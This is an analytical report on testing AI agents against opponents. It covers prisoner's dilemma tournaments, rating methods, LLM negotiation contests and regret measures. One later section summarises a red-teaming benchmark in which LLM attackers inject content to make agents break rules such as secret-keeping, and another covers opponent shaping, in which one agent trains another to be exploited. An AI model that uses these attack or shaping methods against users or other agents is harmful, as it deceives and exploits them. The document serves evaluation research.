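The top eight programs in Axelrod's first tournament cooperated with one another almost throughout, and each scored about 600 against each of the other seven. Their ranking therefore depended on their scores against the weaker programs, especially Downing and Graaskamp, which Axelrod called *kingmakers*. Tit-for-tat scored 597 against Downing, while six of the top eight scored between 158 and 309.

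*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the full table of scores, which shows that tit-for-tat's win depended on a single entrant. If Graaskamp had not entered and the other scores had been the same, the runner-up would have won with an average of 514, against 498 for tit-for-tat.

Rapoport and colleagues used the same scores to test another format. They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, sent each group's winner to a final, and repeated this for all 756,756 possible divisions. Tit-for-tat reached the final more often than any other program but won only 11.0 per cent of the tournaments. The original runner-up won 30.0 per cent, and the program that had come sixth won 24.8 per cent.

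Those two programs both seem to have cooperated with tit-for-tat for 198 rounds and defected in the last two, since each beat it by 600 points to 595, the score that strategy would produce. In a final between cooperative programs, a few points are enough to win. The strategy requires knowing when the game will end, and Axelrod withheld that information in his second tournament. The reanalysis does show that the format affects who wins, but these two programs might have done less well in games of unknown length.

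Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by matches won. Tit-for-tat came last, with no wins, and the two rankings were practically unrelated (a rank correlation of −0.10). In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs and occasional random errors, the correlation was −0.45, so programs that won more matches tended to score fewer points. Ranking by wins therefore has the same drawback as the scoring that Shen and colleagues used.

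### Running the second tournament again

The original code for the second tournament's entries survives, and Knight and colleagues used it to rerun the tournament 25,000 times. The results varied because some programs make random choices. Tit-for-tat won 63 per cent of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen, which had come third in 1980, won 31 per cent. Axelrod ran the tournament only once, and by chance he might have had a more complicated program's success to explain.

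The programs in the field also cooperated unusually often, in 75 per cent of their moves on average, partly because many authors had read about tit-for-tat's first victory and had designed their programs to cooperate with it. To see how other entrants might have changed the result, Knight and colleagues added every possible combination of up to four of 209 later strategies to the original field, which made nearly 79 million tournaments. Tit-for-tat won 85 per cent of those with one added strategy and between 61 and 75 per cent of those with more.

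However, adding four strategies hardly changes a field of 63. When Knight and colleagues entered all 272 strategies together, tit-for-tat dropped out of the top 16, and Borufsen's program, in 16th place, did best of the original entries. Even in the original field, a 1 per cent chance that any move would be flipped by accident pushed tit-for-tat below tenth place. After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players keep retaliating in turn. Many entrants would probably have written more forgiving programs if they had known about the errors, so the noisy version is a little unfair to them.

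### Fields drawn at random

One way to avoid favouring a particular mix of opponents is to use thousands of different mixes. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) drew 11,400 random fields, each containing between 3 and 195 strategies, from a library of 195. Each field played four tournaments: one with a fixed number of rounds, one with random errors, one with a random ending, and one with both errors and a random ending. To compare fields of different sizes, they divided each strategy's rank, counting the winner as 0, by the number of its rivals, so scores run from 0 for first place to 1 for last.

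No strategy did well in all four types of tournament. DBS, a strategy designed for games with errors, had a median of 0 in tournaments with an error rate of up to 10 per cent. Glynatsi and colleagues say it won all of them, but a median of 0 means only that it won at least half. DBS came 13th in the tournaments with a fixed length and no errors, and outside the top 15 in those with a random ending.

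Their advice to players differs from Axelrod's. They agree that it usually pays to be nice and to reciprocate, but they found that winners were often clever and a little envious. In most types of tournament, winners also cooperated about as often as the average member of their field. To follow that last piece of advice, an agent must first find out how often its field cooperates.

Random draws stop a tester from choosing a field that suits a favourite, but they don't solve the problem of copies. If a library contains many variants of tit-for-tat, most fields drawn from it will too, so the weight given to each kind of strategy depends on what programmers happened to contribute. Some strategies also had an advantage because they had been trained against some of their opponents. Ten of the top 15 strategies in the tournaments with a fixed length and no errors came from a project that had used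 machine learning to train them against others in the same library.

*Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* reports 50,000 repetitions of a 200-round tournament among 176 strategies from that library. Tit-for-tat never came first, although it wins most reruns of Axelrod's second tournament.

### Weights that ignore copies

Some researchers have tried to calculate the weights from the results themselves. David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a method called *Nash averaging* in 2018, for zero-sum games. It works as follows:

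1. Make a table of how much each agent wins from, or loses to, every other.
2. Treat the table as a new game, in which two people each pick an agent to play for them.
3. Find an equilibrium of that game, which is a mix of agents that no single agent can beat on average. If there are several, take the most even one.
4. Rate each agent by its average result against that mix.

Suppose the field consists of two agents that always play rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors. With equal weights, paper averages 0.25 points a game, each rock averages 0 and scissors loses 0.25. Paper does best only because someone entered rock twice. Nash averaging gives paper and scissors a third of the weight each and divides the remaining third between the two rocks, so all four agents rate 0. If someone entered a hundred more rocks, all the rocks would still split that same third.

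The method can also give no weight to results against an entrant, even if most real counterparts resemble it. If one agent beats all the others, the equilibrium consists of that agent alone, and the method rates the others only by how badly they lose to it.

In zero-sum games there is a good reason to accept this, because no agent can earn more than the value of the game against the equilibrium mix. If there are several such mixes, they all give the best agents the same rating. In other games, different equilibria can reverse the ranking. In one equilibrium of the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, everybody always defects, and against that field always-defect earns 1.0 points a round, tit-for-tat 0.9 and always-cooperate 0. In another, everybody plays tit-for-tat, and always-defect comes last with 1.4 while the other two earn 3.0.

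Choosing the most even mix doesn't help, because the method would then rate an agent that exploits everybody the same as one that reciprocates. Among the equilibria in which both players use the same mix, the most even is four-ninths always-cooperate and five-ninths tit-for-tat, and all three strategies earn exactly 3.0 points a round against it.

### Weights from evolution

Axelrod also tried another approach, in which strategies that score well become more common. In the simplest version, each strategy's share of the next generation is its current share multiplied by its score and divided by the average score. If the three strategies start with equal shares, always-defect scores highest for two generations and grows to about 41 per cent of the field. But the always-cooperate players it exploits become rarer, so its score drops and it eventually dies out, leaving about 86 per cent tit-for-tat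 and 14 per cent always-cooperate.

The outcome still depends on the starting mix. If always-defect starts with 90 per cent of the field and the other two with 5 per cent each, it takes over completely.

*Alpha-Rank*, which Shayegan Omidshafiei and colleagues introduced in 2019, is designed to remove this dependence. It assumes a population in which everyone uses the same strategy. Occasionally a newcomer tries a different one, which either dies out or spreads to everyone, with a probability that depends on the payoffs. A strategy's rating is the long-run share of time the population spends using it. The method works for games that aren't zero-sum and can handle cycles like the one in rock-paper-scissors.

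In the ten-round game, alpha-Rank puts always-defect first if selection is strong. Always-cooperate can spread among tit-for-tat players because the two strategies earn the same. Always-defect can then displace always-cooperate, and once everyone defects, no single player does better by switching. The top rating correctly goes to the strategy that is hardest to dislodge. But each player earns 1 point a round in a population of defectors and 3 in a population of tit-for-tat players, so an agent's owner has little reason to treat the rating as a measure of quality.

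In 2025, Luke Marris and colleagues proposed *deviation ratings*, a method that keeps the protection against copies and extends it to games that aren't zero-sum. The method works as if a referee drew a pair of strategies at random from a known list and gave one to each player. It finds the list that players would lose most by ignoring, and rates each strategy by what a player would gain or lose by always using it instead of the ones the referee assigns.

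For the ten-round game, the referee's list assigns tit-for-tat to both players about 40 per cent of the time, and otherwise assigns always-defect to one and always-cooperate to the other. A player who follows the referee averages 2.70 points a round. Switching to either tit-for-tat or always-defect would lower the average to 2.37, a loss of 0.33, and switching to always-cooperate would lower it to 2.09, a loss of 0.60. The method therefore ranks tit-for-tat and always-defect equally and always-cooperate last, however many copies of each are in the field.

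From the same payoffs, one method therefore produces a three-way tie, another ranks always-defect first, and the third produces a tie for first place. Each result follows from its method's assumptions, but none of the methods uses information about whom the agent will actually meet. Outside zero-sum games, a tester who uses one of these ratings still has to explain why its imaginary population matters to the agent's owner.

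### Strategies written by language models

Researchers have also put language models into evolving populations. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three prompt styles. GPT-4o then turned the strategies into computer programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds. In some matches, each move had a 10 per cent chance of being replaced by its opposite.

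The table gives the average payoff per round for GPT-4o's strategies with the simplest prompt and no errors.

| Opponent | Aggressive strategies earn | Cooperative strategies earn | Neutral strategies earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.81 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Cooperative | 2.09 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| Neutral | 2.26 | 2.99 | 2.99 |

Most of the cooperative and neutral strategies resembled tit-for-tat, so the aggressive ones couldn't exploit them for long. Aggressive strategies did better than the others only against aggressive opponents.

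Willis and colleagues then set up populations of 12 players. After each tournament, a copy of one player replaced another, and players with higher total payoffs were more likely to be copied. This continued until all 12 had the same attitude. If payoffs made no difference, each attitude's chance of taking over would equal its initial share of the population.

In populations that started with four players of each kind, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies took over in 14 of 100 runs, well below the 33 expected by chance. In populations that started with eight aggressive players and two of each other kind, they took over in 66, almost exactly the 67 expected by chance. The payoff table explains both results. With four of each kind, an aggressive player averages 2.08 points a round and a cooperative one 2.47. With eight aggressive players, all three kinds average 1.94, and one more aggressive player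 would give aggression the advantage.

Claude's aggressive strategies were less effective, taking over in only 4 and 36 of 100 runs from the same two starting points. But its cooperative strategies coped badly with errors. Errors lowered their average score against one another from 2.99 to 2.07 points a round, and aggressive takeovers from the balanced start rose from 4 to 15 per cent of runs.

Asking GPT-4o to criticise and rewrite its strategies helped the aggressive ones most. They became more cooperative, and their average score against cooperative opponents rose from 2.09 to 2.57. Both models are now old, so we can infer little about current ones from these figures. But the method measures how well a strategy does in today's field separately from whether it would still do well if others copied it, while a single tournament score would combine the two.

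### Negotiation tournaments

In a negotiation, the two sides may also fail to agree. Suppose one agent takes 80 per cent of the available gains whenever it makes a deal but drives away six counterparts in ten, so it averages 32 per cent. Another agent takes half the gains and reaches a deal with nine counterparts in ten, for an average of 45 per cent. If every counterpart accepted any profitable offer, the first agent would close every deal and average 80 per cent. Whether the more ruthless agent scores higher therefore depends on how many counterparts are willing to walk away.

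The largest tournament of this kind was modelled on Axelrod's. MIT Sloan, which organised it, says that people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents, which then met in a round robin. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) describe over 180,000 negotiations, from simple sales to contracts with several issues. They found that principles from research on human negotiators also held between AI agents and, to their surprise, that warm agents tended to do better. Like tit-for-tat's victories, this result comes from one field of entrants, and warmth may have helped because the other agents in that field responded well to it.

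Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues ran a smaller, more tightly controlled tournament at Yale for *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026). Five models haggled over the price of second-hand and retail goods, and each was given only its own limit, either the most it could pay as a buyer or the least it could accept as a seller. Every model played both roles against every model, itself included, over the same 600 items, for a total of 15,000 negotiations of up to ten rounds each. Both sides could gain from a deal on 400 of the items, but any deal on the other 200 would leave at least one side worse off, so the right result for those was no deal.

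The models made binding offers through a separate command and used ordinary messages only to persuade, so that there would be no arguments about what counted as an offer. The table covers the 400 items on which both sides could gain. A model's score is its average share of the gains when it made a deal, multiplied by the proportion of negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Model | Share of gains as buyer (%) | Score as buyer (%) | Share of gains as seller (%) | Score as seller (%) |
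|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2 | 46.3 | 77.0 | 73.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 43.4 | 72.6 | 66.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1 | 32.1 | 57.7 | 54.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1 | 33.1 | 49.6 | 45.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3 | 21.0 | 57.6 | 54.7 |

OpenAI's o3 ranked first as both seller and buyer. As a seller, it opened at about three times its minimum price, while the others opened at about twice theirs, but it then made larger concessions and closed 95.6 per cent of its deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer but closed the fewest deals, so conceding quickly didn't even help it reach agreement.

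Below the top two, the order depended on the role. DeepSeek-V3 came third as a buyer and last as a seller, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 were only 0.2 points apart as sellers. With gaps that small, a sixth entrant could easily have changed the order. Each model's results also depended heavily on its counterpart. For example, o3 took 88.4 per cent of the gains when it sold to Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 67.7 per cent when it sold to itself.

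An average over a field can hide a weakness against one opponent, as the results for the 200 items with no mutually beneficial price show. As a seller, GPT-4.1 accepted a loss in 2.3 per cent of its 1,000 negotiations over these items, or 23. It accepted a loss in 11.5 per cent of its 200 negotiations with o3, which is also 23, so it never sold at a loss to the other four buyers. The same calculation for Gemini 2.5 Flash gives 19 losses, all to o3.

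If o3 hadn't entered, both models would have had a perfect record as sellers on these items. An owner who saw only the field average would underestimate the risk of meeting a buyer like o3 by a factor of five. The tournament already has a result for every pairing, so the tester can publish the whole table alongside the average. Readers can then see the worst pairing and how the ranking would change with a different mix of opponents.

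## Whether a fixed or recorded counterpart can stand in for one that responds

A tester could save money by checking a new agent against the complete records of an earlier tournament instead of playing the games again. Security teams often reuse stored attacks this way. But a recording contains only the counterpart's replies to the old agent, and the new agent might have provoked different ones.

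This objection applies to recordings and to counterparts that ignore the agent, but not to scripts that react to the agent's moves, such as tit-for-tat. It does apply to a recording of tit-for-tat's moves from one game, because those moves stay the same whatever the next agent does.

### Two kinds of regret

Suppose an agent cooperates with tit-for-tat for ten rounds and earns 30 points. Constant defection would have earned 14, because a live tit-for-tat would have defected from round two onwards. But against a recording of the counterpart's ten cooperative moves, constant defection would earn 50, so the agent would wrongly seem to have lost 20 points by cooperating.

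Theorists measure such missed opportunities as *regret*, the gap between what a player earned and what it could have earned by some alternative. Write uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) for the agent's payoff in round t after it has made the moves a₁ to aₜ, with the counterpart's replies already taken into account. Ordinary regret, also called external regret, changes the agent's move in each round but leaves the counterpart's moves as they were:

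ordinary regret = the highest sum of uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) for any single move a − the agent's actual total

*Policy regret* assumes that the agent had really played the alternative from the start and that the counterpart had reacted to it:

policy regret = the highest sum of uₜ(a, …, a) for any single move a − the agent's actual total

The table applies both measures to two agents that play ten rounds against tit-for-tat.

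| Tested agent | Actual total | Best single move on the recording | Ordinary regret | Best single move, played live | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 30 | Defect, 50 | 20 | Cooperate, 30 | 0 |
| Always-defect | 14 | Defect, 14 | 0 | Cooperate, 30 | 16 |

The two measures rank the agents in opposite orders. Always-defect has no ordinary regret because cooperating against the nine defections it provoked would have been even worse. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that a learning program can achieve low ordinary regret this way, by making the alternatives look bad.

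### Opponents that never forget

Arora, Dekel and Tewari also proved that no agent can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent with unlimited memory. If an agent opens with a certain move with probability p, an opponent can be designed that gives it nothing after round one when it opens with that move, and 1 point a round otherwise. The agent then loses an average of p points a round. An agent with two moves must open with one of them at least half the time, so against some opponent it loses at least about 500 points on average in a game of 1,000 rounds. Its ordinary regret is zero, because its moves after the first don't affect its score.

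Grim trigger is a milder opponent of the same type. An agent that has defected against it can't discover what cooperation would have earned, however long the game lasts. A tester can find out by restarting a live grim trigger and opening with cooperation instead, but not from a recording of the first game.

An agent can do better if the opponent's behaviour depends only on the agent's last few moves. The agent can then hold one move for a block of rounds longer than the opponent's memory, and use the average payoff over the block to decide whether to change. With a fixed set of moves and payoffs between 0 and 1, policy regret grows no faster than T to the power of two-thirds, where T is the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, the bound is 0.1 points a round after 1,000 rounds and 0.01 after a million. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) relies on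 the similar fact that such an opponent's response settles down once the agent has repeated one policy for as long as the opponent remembers. A tester measuring how a policy does against a reactive opponent should therefore first keep the policy fixed for at least that long.

However, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) note in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* that a player who looks back only one round can still carry old information forward in its own moves. Grim trigger, which defects forever once its opponent has defected, needs to see only the last round, because its own defection in that round shows that the opponent defected earlier.

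### When the two measures agree

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which an agent has low policy regret but high ordinary regret. The opponent gives the agent half a point if it repeats the move it made in the last two rounds, 1 point if it switches after two identical moves, and nothing if its last two moves differed. An agent that never switches scores half a point a round, and no other plan does better in the long run. But on a recording of that agent's game, switching appears to score 1 point in every round, so the agent's ordinary regret is half a point a round.

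They also found a large class of cases in which the measures agree. If both players use learning methods that achieve low ordinary regret and change their behaviour slowly, both also have low policy regret. A slow learner hardly reacts to the agent's last few moves, so a recording of its play closely matches what it would have done if those moves had been different.

Agreement doesn't mean that either player did well. Liu and colleagues observe that two players who both minimise ordinary regret in the prisoner's dilemma end up defecting, although two tit-for-tat players would earn three times as much. They propose a version of policy regret that compares a player with alternatives that include strategies that respond to the opponent, instead of single moves repeated for ever. Two tit-for-tat players have low regret by this measure, but their ordinary regret grows in proportion to the length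 of the game.

### Recorded conversations

Tests of language models often use recorded conversations. The tester feeds the model the user's side of an old dialogue, or the whole dialogue up to some point, and scores what the model says next. *TurnFlow* (2026), a benchmark of conversations with simulated users, compared several ways of running the same 200 test cases. Models passed 36.5 per cent when the user reacted to them and 35.0 per cent when the user's turns came from a recording. They passed 32.5 per cent when the test supplied a whole recorded dialogue and scored only the final answer. They passed the most, 43.5 per cent, when the user gave out prescribed information on schedule regardless of what the model said.

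Although the gap of only three cases in 200 between reacting and recorded users seems to support the use of recordings, recordings made with another model shifted individual results in both directions, towards the result of the model that had produced the recording. An average can therefore be accurate even when many of the individual results partly reflect a model other than the one being tested.

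Recorded conversations can also make a model look better than it would in use. *CONFETTI* (2025), which tests how models call software functions during a conversation, scores each turn after a history in which all the earlier turns are correct, whereas in use the model would have to continue from its own mistakes. The paper acknowledges that a model can pick up the right style from the correct turns, which may inflate its scores later in the conversation.

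A recording is reliable up to the first point where the new agent acts differently from the old one. In the tit-for-tat example, that point is the first move, so the recording gives the right payoff for constant defection in round one and the wrong payoff in the other nine. *The Replay Gap* (2026) measured how soon this happens when a tester swaps the language model inside an agent partway through a task. After an early swap, 92 to 97 per cent of the later decisions took place in situations that differed from the recording. Replay also wrongly predicted every outcome that affected whether the tested policies succeeded. The study does not show how often scoring decisions in the wrong situations would change the ranking of competent agents.

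A related problem arises when developers train an agent against a fixed counterpart. *IB-RL* (2026) defines the *static-counterpart mismatch* as the agent's average reward with its training counterpart minus its average reward with new ones. If an agent learned to defect every round by training against a counterpart that always cooperates, and then met tit-for-tat players, the mismatch would be 3.6 points a round. Testing the agent only with its training counterpart would not reveal this mismatch.

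### The Adaptive Adversaries benchmark

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much difference a responding attacker makes in security tests of language models. Each of their 21 scenarios gives the tested agent an ordinary job, such as reviewing code or summarising a meeting, and lets the attacker write part of the material the agent works on. An automatic check decides whether the agent's output breaks one of the scenario's rules. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as both attacker and tested agent. Each of the nine pairings had five battles in every scenario, for a total of 945.

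A battle proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker writes an input.
2. The tested agent responds, with no memory of earlier rounds.
3. The check decides whether the attack succeeded. If it did, the battle ends.
4. Otherwise the attacker sees the response and the verdict, and tries again, for up to 15 rounds.

This imitates an attacker who opens a new session for every attempt and takes notes. The researchers then scored the same battles as if each had ended earlier. The table gives the percentage of battles in which the attacker had succeeded by each round.

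| Last round counted | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 13.0 | 9.0 |
| 15 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 16.8 | 11.4 |

A tester who allowed one attempt would have found all three models almost perfectly secure. The rates were still rising at round 15, so even the last row isn't a ceiling. GPT-5.4 looks slightly safer than Opus 4.6 at ten rounds and slightly less safe at fifteen, but the gap at fifteen rounds is well within chance. (The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a range of 8.3 to 19.0 per cent over 15 rounds, probably because they have since revised the scoring.)

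### Attackers with and without memory

More rounds give an attacker more chances as well as more information. If each attempt independently had the first round's 0.3 per cent chance of success, attackers would succeed in about 4.7 per cent of battles within 15 rounds. The actual figure was 11.4 per cent, which suggests that the attackers learned from earlier rounds. But the first-round rate is based on only three successes, so this comparison can't confirm that they did.

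In a separate experiment on three scenarios, Jain and colleagues gave attackers 15 attempts each. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts, the replies and the verdicts succeeded in 13 of 36 battles, while those that saw none of this succeeded in 0 of 36. Chance is very unlikely to explain a difference that large.

Most of the successes came from Opus 4.6, which won 11 of its 18 battles with memory, while GPT-5.4 won two of 18. An attacker without memory has no record of its earlier attacks, so part of its disadvantage may be that it repeats them. The experiment didn't include a fixed list of 15 different attacks, which would have avoided repetition without adapting the attacks to the agent. That would be the fairest comparison for a tester deciding whether to replace a stored list with a live attacker.

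### Agents with memory

Another experiment gave the tested agent a memory of earlier rounds too. With Opus 4.6 as the attacker and its instructions unchanged, the attacker's success rate fell from 57.4 per cent (31 of 54 battles) to 31.5 per cent (17 of 54).

Nearly all of that improvement came from the meeting-summary task, one of the three scenarios, where successes fell from 13 of 18 to one. They fell only from 13 to 11 in a task that required keeping a secret, and stayed at five in a task that involved false claims of authority. Memory helps if the agent can recognise a renewed attempt, but these results don't suggest that it helps in every scenario.

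The attacker's instructions in that comparison wrongly implied that the agent would forget. With instructions written for an agent with memory, the attacker succeeded against the same agent in only 14.8 per cent of battles, half its success rate with the inaccurate instructions. A tester who used only the accurate instructions would have reported the lower rate, which is another reason to try several attackers and report the most successful.

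Memory may also create new weaknesses, since an attacker could plant something in one session that takes effect in another. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) found no benchmark that tested such threats. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the agent's memory covered a single battle.

### Replaying the successful attacks

The researchers saved 62 successful sequences of inputs and replayed each one three times against each of the three models. A sequence worked again in 67.2 per cent of trials against the model it had originally beaten, but in only 11.8 per cent against the other two. The next table breaks these averages down by model.

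| Attacks recorded against | Success against Opus 4.6 (%) | Success against GPT-5.4 (%) | Success against Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 44.4 | 13.9 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.8 | 69.4 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.6 | 5.3 | 73.7 |

A tester who used only recordings from Opus 4.6 would rate Gemini the safest of the three models, although live attackers succeeded against it most often. With only recordings from GPT-5.4, Gemini would look the least safe. The individual percentages are rough because Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each supplied only 12 recordings, but no single source gives a fair comparison between models.

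Even on the same model, about a third of the replays failed. Language models give varying answers to the same input, and some of the saved sequences had succeeded partly by luck. If a developer changed an agent and replayed each old attack once, about a third of the attacks would appear to have been fixed even if the change did nothing. To allow for this, the developer can replay the attacks several times against both the old and the new version.

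A live attacker tests a repair better because it can look for a way around the repair. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph that told the agents to distrust later additions that contradicted the original material. Opus 4.6 then attacked agents on six scenarios, and its success rate was 40.7 per cent without the paragraph and 25.9 per cent with it. In two scenarios that involved false authority, successes fell from 23 of 90 battles to none, but in the scenario that required keeping a secret, successes stayed at 18 of 45.

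### How far the results can be trusted

Most combinations of scenario, attacker and tested agent had only five battles. If an agent survives all five, the 95 per cent interval for its true failure rate still extends to 43 per cent. The researchers reran the scenarios with the largest differences, using 20 battles per pairing. In the secret-keeping scenario, attackers beat Opus 4.6 in 30 of 60 battles, GPT-5.4 in six and Gemini in three. In one of the false-authority scenarios, they beat Gemini in 26 of 60, GPT-5.4 in one and Opus 4.6 in none. These opposite weaknesses don't show in the overall rates. Since the researchers picked these scenarios after seeing the first results, the reruns confirm the differences on those scenarios but don't show how common such differences are.

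The paper also reports that three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, in three times as many battles. It counts two inputs as the same only if their text is identical, and no two were, so the totals of 25, 30 and 53 distinct inputs are the numbers of successful battles against each model. They don't show whether different attackers found different kinds of weakness.

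The results also depend on the scoring. A broader check, which looks for forbidden text anywhere in the output, counts 152 successes instead of 108. Under this check, Opus 4.6 has 48 successes in 315 battles and GPT-5.4 has 34, which reverses their order. In one scenario with no successes under the main check, the broader one finds 24 in 45 battles. In some of these, the agent only repeated text the attacker had supplied. The agents had no tools, so success meant a forbidden output rather than a completed theft or payment.

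An agent could resist every attack by refusing to do anything, so the benchmark includes harmless requests. The results on these requests come mainly from an open competition in which teams wrote the code around a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. A language model judged whether each response answered the question and was helpful. The median team passed 96.6 per cent of topics at the first attempt and 99.1 per cent when allowed three. Teams whose agents resisted attacks better weren't noticeably less helpful, but the harmless requests used different scenarios from the attacks, and possibly different versions of the teams' code.

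The three large models were tested only in a small pilot, where they gave helpful answers to 22 of 30 harmless requests without the added paragraph and 23 of 30 with it. There was no sign that the paragraph made them less helpful, though a sample of thirty could easily miss a moderate loss.

### When both sides adapt

In Jain and colleagues' main experiment, the attacker learns and the tested agent doesn't, as in the bargaining tests by Wang and colleagues. If both sides learn, the agent's moves affect what kind of opponent it faces later. Researchers call deliberate use of this effect *opponent shaping*. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) traces it to LOLA, a 2018 method in which an agent uses a model of its opponent to work out how its own moves will change what the opponent learns. M-FOS, from 2022, doesn't use such a model.

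Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, extended the idea to language models. They trained two copies of a small model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, to play 20-round games. Their prisoner's dilemma used the usual payoffs, except that defecting against a cooperator earned 4 points instead of 5. They updated the weights of one copy, the learner, after every game to raise its score. They gave the other, the shaper, a running count of the outcomes over five games and updated its weights only after all five, to raise its total across them. The shaper could therefore gain by giving up points early if that changed how the learner played later.

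| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The figures are average points per round in games played after training. Two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other. When an ordinary learner was paired with a shaper, the learner ended up cooperating almost every time while the shaper defected. The shaper had first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady long enough to keep the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to nothing.

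In matching pennies, a zero-sum game, a player who picks heads or tails at random breaks even on average against anyone. The learner trained with a shaper, a counterpart that influences how it learns, and lost nearly every round, so the training had made it almost as exploitable as a player can be. But a counterpart that shapes an agent isn't necessarily hostile. In the stag hunt, where both players do best by choosing the same risky option, the shaper led the learner to a result that was better for both.

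Extra information alone didn't explain the advantage. When an ordinary learner received the counts for the current game only, both players in the prisoner's dilemma still got 1.00. The results also held for learners that began with a lower or higher tendency to cooperate. But the results come from one small model that chose each move with a single word, so they don't show how well larger models can shape each other in conversation.

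### What a score means when the agent has changed its opponent

The shaper's score of 3.96 depends on an opponent it helped create. By the end, the shaper defected in almost every round, and an agent that does that against a fresh tit-for-tat counterpart averages 1.15 points over 20 rounds with these payoffs. A test against frozen opponents would therefore miss the ability to shape. If the test instead used the finished learner, the shaper's last strategy would score well because of what its earlier strategies had achieved.

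A tester can separate the effects of the agent's changes and its counterpart's by saving copies of both players before and after they adapt. Suppose an agent changes from always-cooperate to always-defect, while its counterpart changes from tit-for-tat to always-cooperate. With the report's usual payoffs and ten-round games, the agent's score rises from 3.0 to 5.0 a round. But the new agent earns only 1.4 against the old counterpart. The change in its own play therefore lowered its score by 1.6 points a round, and the change in the counterpart raised it by 3.6.

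The 5.0 is the relevant score for an owner who will keep dealing with the same counterpart, while the 1.4 is the better guide for one who expects to meet strangers. Either way, the tester should restore the counterpart to its original state before testing the next agent. Otherwise the second agent would meet an opponent that the first had trained, and the scores would depend on the order of testing.

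*Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (2026) points out that when an opponent improves along with the agent, a real improvement in the agent can look like a failure. The paper recommends comparing versions of an agent against a fixed set of opponents that includes some from earlier stages, because a revision may work only against the current ones.

A language model used as a counterpart may not adapt during a test. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) found no learning over 15 rounds of auctions. In first-price auctions, the average deviation in the models' bids was 0.2523 over the first five rounds and 0.2524 over the last five. Such a counterpart responds to the current situation, but a test that relies on it provides little evidence of how an agent would fare against someone who learns.

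### Repeatability and coverage

One reason to use recordings is that they require fewer model calls. Jain and colleagues' live battles took about 28 calls each, while their replays took about seven, because no attacker had to write anything and the recordings ended at the successful round. A recording also gives every agent exactly the same inputs, whereas two agents facing a live attacker soon receive different ones.

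A tester can sometimes correct a recording for the way a new agent would have behaved. *The Replay Gap* suggests a standard statistical method, importance sampling, as an easy approximation to check against live tests. The tester gives each recorded game a weight, equal to the chance that the new agent would have made the recorded moves divided by the chance that the old agent would. Suppose the old agent cooperated with 90 per cent probability in each round and the new one cooperates with 50 per cent. A game in which the old agent cooperated ten times then gets a weight of (0.5 / 0.9)¹⁰, or about 0.003. Most of the records get weights near zero, so the tester needs a great many. And if the old agent never defected, the tester can't use weighting to learn how its counterpart would have answered a defection.

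A script that responds to the agent is often a better compromise than a recording. Running tit-for-tat live takes hardly more work than replaying its recorded moves, and the test is just as repeatable. But a script can only test the agent against attacks that its author thought of.

A live attacker can respond to what the agent does, and its procedure can still be repeatable if the tester fixes and publishes its model, instructions, memory and number of attempts. Another tester won't get the same moves but should get a similar success rate, provided the supplier hasn't changed the model in the meantime. Recordings have a narrower use in checking whether one agent's known failures come back after an update.

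Live attackers have gaps in their coverage too. No attack succeeded under the main check in six of the 21 scenarios in *Adaptive Adversaries*. Jain and colleagues warn that their attackers could try only what their models were able and willing to write, and a person might try things that a language model refuses to write.

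## Whether cooperating with a punisher shows more than prudence

Unlike a recording, a live counterpart can punish defection, but that threat also gives a purely selfish agent a reason to cooperate. If an agent cooperates with tit-for-tat in every round, it may care about its counterpart, or it may only have worked out that defecting would leave it worse off. Both kinds of agent get the same score, but they will behave differently once nobody can punish them.

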